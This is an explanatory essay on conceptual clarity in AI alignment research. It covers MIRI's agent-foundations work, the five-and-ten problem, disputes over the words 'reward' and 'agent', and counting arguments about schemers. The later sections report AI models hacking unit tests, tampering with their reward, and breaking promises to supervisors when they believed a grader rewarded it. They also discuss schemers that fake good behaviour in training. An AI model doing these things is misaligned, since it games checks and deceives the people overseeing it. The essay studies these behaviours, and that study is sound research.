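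By deconfusion he meant being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. When he was ten, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Although he was never as good a mathematician as they were, he was no longer confused by the time he was twenty, because others had since worked out coherent concepts that he could learn.

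Each reader has to redo the work in the free will exercise, whereas Soares wanted results that one person could pass on to another. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena by following an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and expressed it in a few lines of mathematics, which let the field build on it quickly. Soares thought alignment research was still at the stage of Faraday's notebooks.

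### Why not just build it?

Engineers often get things working before anyone has a good theory of them, and Soares expected AI developers to do the same, which worried him. Evolution produced human intelligence without a model to guide it, and although it selected for spreading genes, it produced people who want ice cream and use birth control. Soares argued that if developers reach artificial general intelligence by similar trial and error, they may get a system that pursues something other than what they trained it for, and they will lack the concepts to see why.

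He found his own vocabulary inadequate. If pressed to explain "optimization" or "aiming", he would have to be careful to avoid nonsense. He also had an intuition that the Go program AlphaGo was no threat because it reasoned about a Go board and not the real world, but he could not say what "reasoning about the real world" meant. It can't require knowing that the universe obeys physical equations, since ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned about the world without that idea. He concluded that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and that nobody could yet name the alignment problem precisely.

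Soares took his trouble with "optimization" as a sign that he was confused, and did not infer that optimization doesn't exist. He was less careful in judging what other people said. His list of confused things people said about AI risk in 1998 includes both "isn't intelligence an incoherent concept" and "we could just unplug it". The second is a prediction about what would happen if an AI misbehaved. It may well be wrong, but people can make wrong predictions without being confused, and the way to answer this one is to explain why unplugging would fail.

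He also admitted that progress was hard to see. For the moment, people had to judge it "mostly via abstract arguments", with only weak support from demonstrations. Such results tend to sound obvious once stated, so they don't look like achievements. MIRI had also just decided to keep most new results private unless there was a specific reason to release them, partly because understanding how to build alignable AI might also help people build more powerful AI. Outsiders therefore had little basis for judging the newest research, begun in 2017, though they could still check the older work on agents, which was public.

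### Emmy and the ten dollars

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) is about how an agent can choose well when it is part of the world it is choosing about. It begins with an agent that doesn't have this problem, Alexei, who is playing a video game. For him the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. He only has to find the action *a* with the highest score *f(a)*.

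AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a precise theory of agents like Alexei. It considers every program that could be generating its observations, gives a program of length ℓ a weight of 2^−ℓ so that simpler worlds count for more, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant, who both worked at MIRI, say that AIXI makes them feel they really understand Alexei. But AIXI is uncomputable, so it could not exist in any of the worlds it considers.

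Emmy lives inside her environment. Suppose she can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. She has no function to feed actions into, since which bill she takes is one more fact about the world. The usual method is to work out what she would expect to get given each action, using the formula for conditional probability:

P(B | A) = P(B & A) / P(A)

If Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain that she won't take the five, then P(A) and P(B & A) are both zero for that action. The formula gives 0/0, so she has no estimate of what taking the five would bring her.

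This does no harm while she is taking the ten anyway. Demski and Garrabrant then describe an agent that reasons by logical proof and does come to harm. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take five I get *x*, and if I take ten I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. It receives whichever bill it takes. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the five, although one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the ten. The argument runs as follows, where P is the sentence "if the agent takes five it gets 5, and if it takes ten it gets 0".

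1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent will eventually find it, and will then take the five.
2. In that case P is true. The agent takes five and gets 5, so the first half holds. The second half holds because logicians count "if X then Y" as true whenever X is false, and the agent does not take the ten.
3. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can prove this too.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, whenever one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, one can prove P. In symbols, □(□P → P) → □P, where □ means "is provable".
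5. P is therefore provable, and the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Every step is valid, and P is true. The agent turns down the ten because it has proved that the ten is worth nothing, and the proof works only because it turns down the ten. More thinking does not help, since the agent found the proof because it had enough time to think. The mistake is to use a logical "if" in place of a claim about what *would* happen.

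Demski and Garrabrant consider the obvious fixes. The agent above favours the five because it takes the ten only by default, so one fix is to have it act on whichever proof it finds first. If it looks for short proofs first, it takes the ten. But if someone replaces the world with one that has the same payoffs and is harder to predict, the shortest proof is again spurious.

An agent can still make this mistake when it is uncertain what it will do, as people often suggest any real machine would be. If it is 95% sure it faces this choice, it can make the same mistake when reasoning about the case where it does. Uncertainty can also give an agent new bad reasons for its choices. Suppose an agent would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly, because its circuits would have to be damaged for it to do so, and so it always turns left, whatever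 is actually on the right.

Another option is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, and learn from the results. This works better, but it can teach the agent the wrong lesson. For example, someone applying for a job as a security guard has to convince an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. A random, one-off theft might benefit the applicant because the interviewer could not have foreseen it, but an applicant who routinely steals will not get the job.

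### The world will not hold still

Emmy is also smaller than her world, which undermines Bayes' rule for updating on evidence. The rule moves probability between hypotheses a person already has and can't supply a missing one. Emmy can't hold in her mind a complete description of a world that includes her. When the true hypothesis is missing, her probabilities can swing back and forth forever, and they may not match how often things happen. She can still predict nearly as well as her best hypothesis, but this does not guarantee that she will act well.

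Even the distinction between map and territory causes problems here. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and are determined to prove it wrong, so no map he draws can be accurate. He knows that his map is not the road, but drawing it changes the route the builders take.

One possible answer is that there is no fact about what would have happened if Emmy had done something else. Demski and Garrabrant take this idea seriously. Whoever sets up the five-and-ten problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, so perhaps the "correct" answer comes from that setup. But they say that calling these what-ifs subjective "doesn't dissolve the mystery", because intelligent agents do *something* when they decide. People have no trouble taking the ten. Someone who knows he will take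 it might make the absurd prediction that he would have to be blind to take the five, yet he still sees that the five is worse. Demski and Garrabrant can't explain how he does this.

By Yudkowsky's standard, they have not dissolved the question. But they have replaced a vague worry about choice with a short program that makes a definite mistake, and anyone with another account of choice can test it on the program.

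### Giving up the word too early

A LessWrong post about tabooing words describes how people go wrong by stopping too soon. Someone asks an opponent to explain the colour red, gets no good answer, and claims to have dissolved the idea of qualia, the felt qualities of experience. The post points out that an opponent's failure to define a term doesn't prove you right about it. Likewise, if someone can't say what he means by an AI's "real goal", that doesn't prove his critic right.

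The author gives an example of what to do instead. Bob and Carol both define surprise as observing an event of low probability. Alice points out that seeing a car with the licence plate 8713 that morning was very improbable but didn't surprise her. Bob decides that his concept was misguided and stops using the word. Carol thinks something else may be behind the concept, perhaps related to how long a description the event needs or to uncertainty about logical facts, and tries to work out what it is.

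A commenter replied that Bob wasn't playing the game properly, because he should have tried another description when his first failed to convey what "surprise" conveyed. The commenter is right about the rules, and the author partly conceded the point. But the warning was about how people use the technique, and a person who wants to get rid of an opponent's concept has little reason to try a second description.

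MIRI's favourite result resembles Carol's attempt. Mathematicians say that an unproved conjecture is "probably" true, although it is either true or false and nothing about it is random. Bob would have stopped using the word. MIRI researchers instead developed logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner could sensibly assign probabilities to mathematical statements before proving them. Soares did not claim that it fully explains such reasoning, but he was pleased that researchers could now write down a theory of this kind, which nobody could do a few years earlier. He added that it was neither useful to machine learning researchers nor meant for them.

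### How would anyone know?

In 2021 Adam Shimi, who had come to alignment from the theory of distributed computing, tried to make the idea easier to check. GreaterWrong's *Deconfusion* page lists two of his posts, from June and August of that year. The first defined deconfusion as reducing a subject to ideas one understands better, "with an application in mind". It also listed signs that someone is confused: they contradict themselves from one day to the next, use a word in two senses without noticing, or argue with someone without ever finding the point their disagreement depends on.

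Shimi compared deconfusion to writing a program nobody yet knows how to write. He called the end product a handle, which might be a formal definition, a list of examples or even a story. People can judge a handle by whether it fits their initial intuitions and helps with the application. Some work instead produces a new language for building handles, which can be judged by whether people later manage to build them. He put Cartesian frames, a MIRI framework for describing agents, in this group. Because deconfusion can be tested in these ways, he claimed that it is easier to prove wrong than most formal fundamental research.

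Shimi's test depends heavily on the application, though, and he let anything count as one, including curiosity. If the aim is to satisfy one's own curiosity, the only evidence that a handle helps is that its maker feels satisfied, and Yudkowsky had warned that people can feel this after merely refuting something. The test is much stricter when someone else needs the result for a job. Another participant suggested checking whether the idea can be formalized with little further effort, as it should be if the confusion is really gone. Shimi thought many applications don't require formalization. After talking to Soares, he agreed that his own proposal fell short of deconfusing "deconfusion", because it had not yet made the work any easier.

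### What became of the programme

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to die soon. In 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on it, while admitting to disappointment with the concrete results. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) then quoted Soares as saying that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He wasn't sure whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory behind it was flawed. The researchers' own sense of progress was a poor guide to whether the research would succeed, and outsiders couldn't have corrected it because the work was private.

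This verdict applied to the private work begun in 2017, not to *Embedded Agency*. The private work aimed at new foundations for AI that did not rely on the usual training methods. Research on embedded agents continued alongside it, and in the same update MIRI named two public results that addressed Emmy's difficulties. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames treat the boundary between agent and environment as dependent on how one divides up the situation, rather than fixed. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, models reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true one.

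In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo (2024), MIRI's new chief executive, announced that policy and communications would now probably take priority over research. He wrote that the field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed, and that an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI looked like a better hope, though a slim one. One colleague disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best. That June MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time.

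In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee speaking only for themselves called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. They also said an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but produced essentially nothing.

### Dissolved or abandoned

People stop working on a question whether it has been dissolved or abandoned, so their stopping doesn't show which happened. Yudkowsky's test, whether the puzzle remains after it has been explained, can distinguish the two. The test can be made more exact for Emmy's problem. Someone who claims to have dissolved it should be able to explain why the proof-searching agent takes the $5, and give a general rule for choosing that has the agent take the $10, still works when the world is hard to predict, and doesn't lead the security guard to steal.

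MIRI never claimed to have dissolved the question. It said it dropped the work for lack of time, which has no bearing on whether the question was a good one. Demski evidently thought it was. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024), written when he was out of a job, he said he would mostly stop worrying about money for a while and get back to his research.

A sceptic could say that a group that works on its own confusions for a decade and then stops was probably asking bad questions. The best reply is that Faraday's notebooks also left questions unresolved until Maxwell read them, and that a question can outlast the people who first asked it. The comparison flatters MIRI, because Faraday had discovered phenomena that others could reproduce with magnets and wire, whether or not they followed his thinking. *Embedded Agency* has something a little like that in the five-and-ten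 proof, which any logician can check without sharing MIRI's views about AI, but outsiders have nothing comparable to check in the work MIRI kept private.

The question also remains under MIRI's present strategy. Malo reports that Soares and Yudkowsky think humans should not attempt alignment at their current level of ability, but should first find ways to make smarter humans and leave the problem to them. A reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter was surprised that MIRI would not even sponsor the departing team. The reader reasoned that a pause is only worth having if someone uses the time, and that the smarter humans would presumably want as much earlier work as possible to start from.

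## “Reward” and “agent”: disputes over what a technical name implies

Soares admitted that he could not explain "optimization" without risking nonsense. "Agent", "goal" and "reward" raise a similar problem, because people used these words about one another long before applying them to machines. Someone who calls a trained network an agent that seeks reward may be describing what it does, or may be attributing a human motive to it because of the word. Alignment researchers have tried the taboo on both "agent" and "reward".

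### The alignment problem without agents

*Tabooing ‘Agent’ for Prosaic Alignment* tries to state the alignment problem without relying on "agency", "goals" or "optimization". Prosaic alignment means aligning AI that developers build with roughly today's methods. The paper describes those methods as a search, in which developers use a great deal of computing power to look through a vast space of possible models for one that passes a test. In the simplest version, they draw models at random, with some kinds more likely to come up than others, and stop at the first one that passes.

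Developers can test a model in only a small fraction of the situations where they will use it. Many different models would pass the same tests, and they may behave differently in other situations. A benign failure is random or stupid behavior with little effect on the world, while a malign failure is competent behavior that nobody wanted. In one thought experiment, a robot passes simulated tests of clearing garbage dumps. Once released, it clears a real dump by building self-replicating nanobots that eat garbage and then consume the Earth. The robot knows only how to make these nanobots from things found in a dump. The example doesn't depend on any claim about what the robot wants.

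The author then reintroduces agency as a hypothesis. It holds that if the search favours models with short descriptions and the test covers a wide enough range of situations, many of the models that pass will work internally by expected utility maximization, meaning they assign values to outcomes and pick the action with the highest probability-weighted average value. The author calls this "hand-wavy" and gives reasons to doubt it, including the difficulties Emmy has as part of her own world.

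The word is back in use, but it now stands for a claim that may be false, and someone can worry about the nanobots without accepting that claim. Readers carried the exercise further. One wanted to replace "model" with "algorithm", because to many people "model" suggests that the system is trying to represent the problem faithfully. Another pointed out that one can describe a thermostat as optimizing the room or the room as optimizing the thermostat. The author replied that they meant a particular kind of computation, which stores goals and a picture of the world and searches for actions that further the goals, and that they couldn't see the thermostat or the room doing this. The reply gives researchers something to look for inside a network, though another reader doubted that finding a network's goals would be much easier than understanding the whole network.

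### What reward does to a network

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and a program or a person scores the results. The score is called the reward. A standard textbook describes the method as learning what to do so as to "maximize a numerical reward signal". In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, argued that such descriptions do not imply that a clever enough system would end up pursuing reward itself. He thought many people had drawn that conclusion, and he had once believed something similar.

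He later specified that he meant policy-gradient methods, in which training adjusts the probabilities of a network's actions directly. REINFORCE, the simplest of them, changes the network after an action like this:

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and π(a | s) is the probability the network assigns to action *a* in situation *s*. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely. R is the reward, and α sets the size of the step. The reward multiplies the change, so a larger reward makes the action just taken more likely by a larger amount, and a reward of zero produces no change. PPO, a widely used refinement, compares the reward with what was expected and limits the size of each change, but it still uses reward to scale the change.

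For example, a robot might have a single weight, *w*. When it sees a can, it picks the can up with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−w), and otherwise drives past. The direction term after a pick-up is 1 − *p*. In this example, α is 1, and the trainer gives a reward of 1 for picking up a can and 0 for driving past.

1. At the start *w* is 0, so the robot picks up half the cans.
2. It picks one up. The weight rises by 1 × 1 × 0.5 to 0.5, and the probability rises to 62%.
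3. It picks up another. The weight rises by 0.38 to 0.88, and the probability rises to 71%.
4. It drives past one. The reward is 0, so nothing changes.

If the trainer now stops giving rewards and freezes the weight, the robot will keep picking up 71% of the cans. Reward was never one of its inputs. An observer could say that the robot wants reward, wants cans, or wants to move its arm, and each description fits everything it has done. To tell these descriptions apart, the observer has to give the robot a choice where they imply different actions.

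Suppose that instead of driving past, the robot can press the button that dispenses reward, and that a press gives a reward of 10. It starts with a one in a thousand chance of pressing, so *w* is about 6.9. In roughly nine out of ten runs of 100 tries, it never presses, and training makes it slightly more reliable at picking up cans. But a single press lowers *w* by almost 10, to about −3.1, and from then on the robot presses 96% of the time.

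The formula and the rewards were the same in every run, but the robots ended up different because only some of them happened to find the button. Averaged over both actions, weighted by their probabilities, the update favours the button from the start, but only about half the robots will find it in a run of 1,000 tries. So the formula alone doesn't determine whether a trained system will go after reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* makes a similar point about large models, whose training can have a rich-get-richer pattern in which the result depends on which strategies the model tries first.

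### Trash, pizza and blue walls

Turner also predicted that reward would probably not become the main thing a trained system cares about. To argue for this, he tabooed the word "reward", replacing it with "cognition-updater", and imagined a person pressing a cognition-updater button whenever an AI puts trash in a can. The AI's network is probably dealing with trash at those moments, so each press strengthens its routines for doing so. Turner asked why the AI would want to press the button itself once it learned what the button does. Pressing it would reinforce button-pressing, and an AI that cares about putting trash away has a reason not to turn itself into one that doesn't. The question is easy to miss when the button is said to dispense "reward", since people normally want rewards.

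One objection is that an AI might think early in training, "if I put this away, I'll get reward", and that training would strengthen the thought. Turner replied by asking readers to suppose that the AI is in a blue room. They don't expect it to think "if I put this away, the wall will be blue" and become devoted to blue walls, so he asked why they expect this with reward. This is a good answer for a robot that starts out knowing nothing, but a poor one for a language model, which has read about reward in its training text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed that case, and has since said that he no longer endorses the argument.

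Another objection was that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. He replied that this "would prove too much", because the same argument fails for evolution, as Soares's example of birth control shows. He was applying the test for a fully general counterargument, and he applied it fairly. If the robot gets reward only when it reaches a red object, selecting for reward selects equally for reaching red objects.

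Turner allowed for exceptions. He accepted that AIXI, which chooses actions by their expected reward, would seize control of its reward. He also accepted that an AI might press its reward button by chance early on and learn to keep pressing it, so he advised keeping the button away until the AI could understand what pressing it would do. In a footnote, he admitted that most people would probably choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. That fits awkwardly with his view that people learn to value things other than reward, although he said he didn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal.

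He also had to correct his own description of reward. He first wrote that policy-gradient reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. In November 2022 he changed this, because it is not true in general, to say that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. His term "cognition-updater" also implies that reward changes a way of thinking, but the formula contains only weights and probabilities, and the robot with one weight has no thoughts to update.

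Others objected to how much the essay seemed to cover. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. For systems that plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward, "it optimizes reward" describes what the program computes each time it acts, and the description doesn't depend on the connotations of "reward".

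Turner also reported a disagreement with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, who had presented the reward-maximizing view at an alignment workshop. When Turner questioned him, Bengio was incredulous that he disagreed. A commenter suggested that the two meant different things. Bengio may have meant that training looks for a system that gets as much reward as possible, while Turner meant that the resulting system need not be trying to get any. Both claims are true of the can-collecting robot. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio had been talking about what trained systems would do in new situations, and said that Bengio later seemed to back down. This is only Turner's account, but if the commenter was right, they were using "maximize" in different senses, as Albert and Barry did with "sound".

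### A loop called UNDERSTAND

In 2024 Turner's *Dreams of AI alignment* extended the complaint to much of the field's vocabulary. The title comes from "Dreams of AI Design", a Sequences post in which Yudkowsky criticized people who give nonsense a suggestive name and then read meaning into it. Turner took most of his argument from McDermott (1976), *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, which complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". A programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to show, and is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott told him to call it G0034 and see whether he could convince anyone that G0034 does some part of understanding. The programmer could also name it for what it does, as in NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER, and then argue that understanding consists of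 finding such intersections.

The complaint is also made outside alignment. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell adopted McDermott's phrase for such names, "wishful mnemonics", and listed their lure as one of the fallacies in how people think about AI, according to *wishful mnemonics* (2023).

Turner listed more than a dozen suspect terms. He argued that "reward" implies something that attracts the decision-making system, and that "agent" implies volition when it often means only that developers used reinforcement learning. "AIs are incentivized to" gets the causation backwards, because reward shapes the AI and the AI may not pursue the reward. A "discount rate" makes later rewards count for less in training, but the name suggests that the AI itself will care less about later events. He also objected to amateur theorizing about whether "schemers" would be simpler than "saints", a question central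 to that year's dispute over counting arguments.

Turner agreed that some of these words were useful, and he didn't ask people to stop using all of them in public. He wanted people to translate them in private, for example by thinking of an "optimal" system as an "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations". McDermott's advice was different, because G0034 means nothing and whoever uses it has to supply the argument, whereas Turner's phrase is supposed to be accurate already. One reader, in the longer discussion of *Dreams of AI alignment*, worried that such substitutes make people feel that they understand things they don't. This reader thought that "agency" is not well described as "trained by reinforcement learning", and that nobody yet knows what would describe it well.

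Turner also wrote that a lot of the case for AI accident risk came down to "a set of subtle word games". One commenter agreed that the terms were suggestive and that many arguments for risk were poor, but pointed out that neither fact shows that the good arguments depend on the terms. As a test, they used Ajeya Cotra's argument that for a sufficiently powerful AI under weak human control, a coup would eventually be the move that maximizes reward. The commenter said this argument would still stand if "reward" were replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". Turner thought that without the word "reward", it was harder to justify singling out Cotra's hypotheses about what the AI would pursue.

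The substitution supports both of them. The claim that a coup would produce the most of whatever led to reinforcement still holds, but it is easier to see that the argument also depends on the AI pursuing that thing beyond the situations it was trained in, which needs separate support. The commenter thought that Cotra had been careful about this. Turner replied that he had not meant the essay to establish the "word games" claim and was only mentioning another of his beliefs. The current version on his own site, *Danger of suggestive terminology*, leaves the sentence out and adds "reasoning" models and "hallucination" to the list.

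Another commenter said that by "expectation" he meant a weighted average over a probability distribution, and that he didn't want to prove this every time he used the word. He suggested correcting people only when they draw a bad conclusion from a term. Turner answered that he mostly did so, but that misleading words hurt new researchers, and estimated that he had lost about 3,000 hours to them himself. A third participant objected to unpacking words into longer phrases and preferred to ask for a typical example. If someone says that "unbounded optimization wants to take over the world", the example might be an AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible. That makes it easy to question whether anything like current AI would "want" shoes in that way.

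The best reply concerned terms defined by behaviour. One reader had compared "goal-directed optimizer" to a dragon marked on a map by people who had never seen one. Someone answered that today's AI agents are obviously well described as pursuing goals, though perhaps stupidly, since they follow instructions. In the same way, anything shaped like a chair that people sit on is well described as a chair, even without a theory of chairs. If "pursues a goal" means only this, it implies nothing about a system's insides and gives no assurance about what the system will do in circumstances unlike those in which people have observed it. Turner had himself defined a "reward optimizer" by behaviour, as a system that reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward, whether or not it represents reward internally. An experimenter can test for this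 by offering a system that choice.

### What the experiments found

By 2025 language models were cheating on coding tasks often enough that many people thought Turner had been wrong. This is usually called reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. Olli Järviniemi withdrew his favourable review of the 2022 essay, then restored it after deciding that the essay's basic point held, since it is not true by definition that a trained system will pursue reward. But he now thought reward-seeking in various forms was very likely, and called Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hacking of unit tests (small automatic checks that a piece of code works) a real example.

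Turner replied late that year that "reward hacking" was another misleading name. The term covers both a system that tampers with its reward because it seeks reward and one that satisfies the test in an unintended way, for instance by writing the expected answers into its code. He called the second behavior specification gaming and said his essay had never been about it. On tampering, he cited an Anthropic experiment in which Claude changed its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

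Much of the evidence on cheating therefore does little to show whether models pursue reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured how often models cheated on HumanEval, a set of programming problems outside their training environment. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated at a rate of 0.03 before any of the training and 0.38 after reinforcement learning. Another, Qwen3-8B, went from 0.03 after preparatory training on examples to 0.17 after reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two sibling models on identical tasks and found substantially more hacking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero than in DeepSeek-V3, which had gone through much less reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concluded that such behaviour is a structural consequence of training capable models on imperfect measures of what people want. All three are good evidence that training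 on a flawed score produces cheating. But we would expect this whether the models had come to pursue reward or training had simply strengthened shortcuts that worked, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to one.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI describe an experiment that bears on the dispute. They point out that a model that follows its developers' intentions behaves identically to one that follows its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. To tell the two apart, they changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the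 other's implied the reverse. They did this through training because a model might disbelieve such a claim in its instructions, or recognise a test. Both copies then received a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The model was a version of OpenAI's o3 taken during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Late in that process, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. In 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers as training went on. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set other parties against each other, with no grader involved. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards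 the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training in reward hacking.

These are large effects, and the 9% is harder for Turner to explain than the 87%. The late version broke its promise about as often before it had read any of the documents, so telling it that the grader rewarded finishing changed little. Telling it that the grader rewarded honesty made it abandon the task 91% of the time. This looks like his own test, and the model chose what it believed would be rewarded over finishing the task. However, documents about honesty may bring honesty to mind whatever they say about the grader. Højmark and colleagues suspect that this is why both copies of the early version kept their promises more often than before. But this effect can't easily explain why the gap between the copies grew so much during training.

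Their definition of reward-seeking leaves out the part of the question that Turner cared about most. They measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, and they state that this measure does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to protect some other aim. They cite Turner's essay for the point that a model can get high reward without any concept of reward.

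*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested simpler systems, training agents with PPO, one of the algorithms Turner had named. The agents' reward included a capped signal modelled on satisfying a need, and they had an easy action that reset the need. In both tasks tried, they learned to press the reset and stopped solving the task. According to the follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), solving the task was the optimal policy under that reward. The result is awkward for both sides, because the agents did what Turner had thought improbable without some special explanation, but they gave up reward for an easier option rather than maximizing it. The one-weight robot fails in a similar way when it stumbles on its button, except that its button gives more reward. When the reset carried a modest penalty, the agents solved the task.

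### Whether the new words changed anything

Turner's term "cognition-updater" has not replaced "reward". Højmark and colleagues' term "grader" is more useful, because what a grader rewards can differ from what a developer wants, and an experimenter can vary the two separately. One can't trace their experiment to Turner's renaming, since they also draw on several other writers on reward-seeking. But his essay did contribute a distinction between getting reward and seeking it, and it described a choice that would show the difference.

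Others have since tried to predict when the difference will appear. In *Physics of RL*, a mathematical model from 2026, a system can solve each task either by habits specific to the task or by reasoning about what the grader wants, and it gets better at whichever it uses more. If reasoning about the grader starts with some advantage and carries over between tasks at least as well as the habits do, adding more varied tasks will eventually make it the more common approach, even if it was rare at the start. *Physics of RL* warns against taking the details seriously, and proposes testing the prediction on small models in which researchers can set the size of the advantage. Turner had suggested in 2022 that a broad curriculum might strengthen thinking about reward, because such thinking would help with both mazes and sonnets. The o3 result is compatible with this, but Højmark and colleagues compared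 stages of one training run and did not vary how diverse the tasks were.

The newer term, "reward-seeking", also needed clarification. One reader asked whether it would include an AI that is rewarded for its user's step count and forces the user to exercise by threatening to kill them. The author answered that the term describes whether a system thinks about the process that grades it, not whether the outcome is good or bad.

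Turner has also specified what would prove him wrong. A system would have to choose reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks, after ordinary reinforcement learning and without instructions to seek reward. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it. The o3 model did not have to tamper with anything. The PPO agents did act on their own reward signal, but only in two tasks and with a reset the experimenters had provided.

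## Does an AI have a real goal? The 2024 dispute over counting arguments

A system whose goal is its grader's approval will do well in training, and so will a system with a quite different goal if it has worked out that doing well now will help it achieve that goal later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calls the second kind of system a schemer. He has since moved to Anthropic, where he works on the values of its model Claude.

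He sets three conditions for scheming. The system has to know that it is in training and what training rewards. It has to care about something beyond the end of the "episode", his term for the period over which training pushes it to do well. And it has to expect that a good score now will bring power later, to itself or to other AIs. A system that lies only because training happened to reward lying doesn't meet these conditions.

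### Paperclips, staples and happiness

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model can earn that reward without scheming if it values the coins, something that nearly always goes along with them, or the reward itself. These are fairly specific goals. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it wants them over all time and not just during the episode, because each of these goals gives it a reason to collect coins for now and wait. Far more schemers than non-schemers would therefore score well, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument.

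He does not rely on it, because it ignores how strongly training selects among goals. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, yet people build cars. In a toy example, he supposes that there are 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal. If each step of training can halve the range of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million. This works only if training favors non-schemers in some way, since a step that treats both alike leaves the odds unchanged.

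He also doubts that individual goals are the right things to count. Suppose Bob ate out in a neighbourhood with ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican one, and nobody knows which food he likes. If we treat every restaurant as equally likely, there is a 91% chance that he ate Chinese food. If we treat the two cuisines as equally likely, the chance is 50%. Training might likewise favour or disfavour schemers as a class, however many of them there are.

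Carlsmith gives most weight to a weaker version, the "hazy counting argument". On this version, there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer and still score well, so without a good story about why training won't produce one, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of ways still matters. Carlsmith sees no reason to take seriously the possibility that a model behaves well because it wants the staff who built it to get raises, since so few goals would lead to that. He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal", and worries in a footnote that it may persuade him only because the people around him take scheming seriously.

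Both versions assume that scheming works. A schemer usually tries to protect its goal by giving training no reason to change it, but training keeps adjusting the whole network anyway. Carlsmith imagines stacking bricks in the desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting his brain to make him better at stacking. He might end up obsessed with bricks, or wanting to give to very different charities. Plotting also takes effort that an honest system can spend on the task.

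He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, is somewhat better than humans, and was trained with roughly 2023 methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. He said the number was a gut estimate.

### Sixteen rules that fit

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same argument leads to a false conclusion. Neural networks have to learn fairly specific rules to handle cases they haven't seen. Networks that merely memorize their training examples can do anything on other cases, so there are far more of them. The argument therefore implies that, other things equal, we should expect training to produce networks that memorize and fail on everything new.

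In a small example, a network reads four bits, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes if the first bit is 1 and no otherwise. There are 16 possible inputs, and training covers 12 of them. A rule that gets those 12 right can still answer yes or no to each of the other four, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rules fit the training data. Only one of them is right about all four unseen inputs. If the 16 rules were equally likely, the network would learn the right one about 6% of the time, and on average it would get half of the unseen inputs right, no better than guessing.

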